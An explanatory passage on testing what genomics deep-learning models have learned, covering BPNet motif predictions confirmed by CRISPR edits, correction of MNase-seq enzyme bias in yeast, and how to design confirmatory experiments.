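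Even a very large cohort only shows that a feature goes together with the disease. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it. They can do this in the model's input or in the world, and the two measure different quantities:

$$f(x_j{=}a,\,x_{-j})-f(x_j{=}b,\,x_{-j}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_j{=}a)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(x_j{=}b)]$$

The expression on the left measures how much the model relies on feature $j$, and the one on the right measures how much the feature affects the real outcome, where $do$ means that somebody actually sets its value. The two differ for a leaked billing code. Deleting the code for palliative care from the model's input lowers the predicted risk of death, but deleting it from the hospital's records doesn't help the patient.

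The expression on the right is probably zero for fragment length, though length could still be a useful warning sign. Alzheimer's would presumably cause the changes in length, so cutting the fragments shorter wouldn't cause the disease. An experiment on the mechanism would instead have to start the disease process in cells or animals and check whether fragment lengths change in the predicted regions.

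### Editing DNA that a model highlighted

Interventions are easier for models of DNA, because biologists can edit the bases that the model takes as input. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network called BPNet on data from mouse stem cells. Given 1,000 bases of DNA, it predicts how strongly four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind at each position. They did not give the network the motifs that the factors recognise.

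The researchers scored every base's contribution to the predictions and grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs. They found the known motifs for Sox2 and Klf4 and the joint motif of Oct4 and Sox2. They also found motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, two factors that were not in the training data, and new binding measurements for both factors confirmed these motifs. Five networks trained on different subsets of the DNA regions yielded much the same motifs.

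BPNet's predictions also went beyond known motifs. It predicted that Nanog binds more strongly when a second motif lies at certain distances, which recur about every 10.5 bases. This is roughly one turn of the DNA helix, so the two motifs would face the same side. The network also predicted that a Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby, but a Nanog motif doesn't help Sox2.

To test this, Avsec and colleagues chose a stretch of the genome with both motifs. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other, grew three separate cell lines for each edit, and measured binding again.

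| Edited motif | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit, weaker at the nearby Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, weaker nearby |

All four results matched the predictions. The most informative is that editing the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged. A biologist would expect a factor to stop binding when its own motif is broken, whatever the network had learned, but the predicted one-way relationship between the two factors could easily have been wrong.

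The evidence still comes from only one place in the genome, which the researchers picked because it had the right motifs and periodic Nanog binding. The three cell lines show that the result is repeatable there, not that it holds elsewhere. Breaking a motif also doesn't test the 10.5-base rule directly. One could do that by inserting five bases between two motifs, which would turn them to opposite sides of the helix, and comparing the effect with that of inserting ten or eleven.

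Data from another kind of experiment support the motifs more broadly. Other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded where the DNA became more or less accessible. These places contained more of BPNet's highly ranked motif sites than of those from two traditional programs. Since then, the motif database *JASPAR 2026* has added motifs from BPNet models for 240 human factors, after checking them against laboratory evidence from outside living cells.

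### An assay bias that the model learned

Laboratory data can also contain a shared artefact. MNase-seq maps nucleosomes with an enzyme that cuts the exposed DNA between them. The enzyme cuts some sequences, especially those rich in A and T, more readily than others, so the data reflect this bias as well as the nucleosomes. A model trained on such data can do very well on chromosomes left out of its training data, because the enzyme has the same bias on every chromosome.

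In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in yeast. Their method, PISA, calculates a SHAP value $P_{i\to j}$ for the effect of each input base $i$ on the prediction at each position $j$. Ordinary attribution scores add up a base's effects over the whole output, which hides where they occur. In PISA's maps, the enzyme's preferences appeared as a narrow band, because a base affects cutting only nearby.

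The researchers then used the fact that every nucleosome has two ends, about 150 bases apart. A base that helps to hold a nucleosome in place affects both ends equally, while a base that attracts the enzyme affects only the end next to it. For a base $i$ near the left end $l$ of a nucleosome whose right end is $r$, subtraction therefore isolates the enzyme's part:

$$P_{i\to l}-P_{i\to r}=\text{effect of base } i \text{ on cutting at } l$$

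Adding up these differences gave an estimate of the enzyme's bias along the genome. McAnany and colleagues trained one network to predict only this bias and froze its weights. They then trained a second network, adding its output to the frozen network's, so that it had to learn only what the bias didn't explain. They searched the bias network for transcription factor motifs and found none, so the correction probably hadn't removed the effects of those motifs.

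Before the correction, the model had learned real motifs, but they were hard to tell apart from the many patterns that attract the enzyme. After it, the remaining motifs were recognisable and known to affect nucleosomes, including those of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1. *ChromBPNet*, the forerunner of this correction, had given a similar result for a different cutting enzyme. A model that finds a known feature can therefore still be wrong about new ones. Someone who had found Reb1's motif in the uncorrected model might have trusted the unfamiliar patterns next to it, many of which came from the enzyme.

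The correction can't remove a bias that affects both ends of a fragment equally, such as a preference for sequencing fragments with a certain composition. That bias would cancel out in the subtraction and so remain in the corrected model.

McAnany and colleagues also tested the corrected model by designing changes to yeast DNA. In one design, three mutations were meant to move a nucleosome off a binding site near the gene *PHO5*. Two of the mutations created a new Abf1 motif. The researchers made the strain with CRISPR, and the nucleosome moved as predicted. Of two further designs, one worked and the other didn't, because the model had wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. The researchers used MNase-seq again to measure the results, so the enzyme's preferences could have slightly affected the measurements, but changing three bases is unlikely to make a whole nucleosome appear to move.

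### A confirmatory design

These studies were partly exploratory, and the researchers chose what to test after seeing what their models had learned. A confirmatory study tests a claim that the researchers have written down before collecting the new data. For the two kinds of claim discussed here, it could look like this:

| Part of the design | Fragment length in Alzheimer's | Motifs in DNA |
|---|---|---|
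| Fixed in advance | The 11 features, their weights and the cut-off for a positive test | The sites, the edits, the direction of each effect and the smallest change that counts |
| Sample | About 330 new people from places with different routines | Sites drawn at random from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking |
| Negative controls | Blood from one person processed after different delays; people with other brain diseases | Edits of the same size in nearby DNA with low scores |
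| Competitor | The methylation classifier, on the same people | A traditional motif search, on the same sites |
| Counts as a failure | The score follows the processing delay, or length does no better than methylation | Edits at top-ranked sites have no more effect than edits at bottom-ranked ones |

Researchers should predict whether each edit will raise or lower binding, because a prediction that binding will merely change is too easy to satisfy. If every edit changes binding a little, random guesses about the direction have a 5.5% chance of being right for at least eight of ten edits. The chance of being right for at least nine is 1.1%, so nine out of ten would be a reasonable requirement.

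The cut-off for a positive test also needs fixing, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new hospital's equipment raises everyone's score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the old cut-off labels many healthy people as ill.

Most studies test only the top-ranked features, without the comparison to bottom-ranked ones that would show whether the ranking helps. Suppose edits at eight of the ten top-ranked sites change binding. If edits at only one of the ten bottom-ranked sites do, a random ranking would produce a gap at least this large about 0.3% of the time. If edits at seven of the bottom ten do, a random ranking would match or exceed the gap half the time, and the eight successes are weak evidence about the model. Testing bottom-ranked sites can also reveal features the model missed. For the Alzheimer's classifier, researchers could similarly compare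 the 11 selected features with random sets of 11 from the other 2,467.

Experiments with negative controls also need a positive control, such as an edit known to abolish binding. If that edit has no effect, the measurement has failed, and finding no effect elsewhere is uninformative. The people who process and measure the samples should not know which come from patients and which from control subjects, and every batch should include both.

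Finally, the researchers report every test, including the failures. Zhou and colleagues found in their audit that only about 3% of genomics papers tested an interpretation in the laboratory, so each result matters a lot. Failures can easily be left out of later accounts, as happened with the yeast designs. McAnany and colleagues reported that two of the three designs worked, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 94%. In its press release, the Stowers Institute for Medical Research (2026), where the work was done, said only that "the predictions worked".
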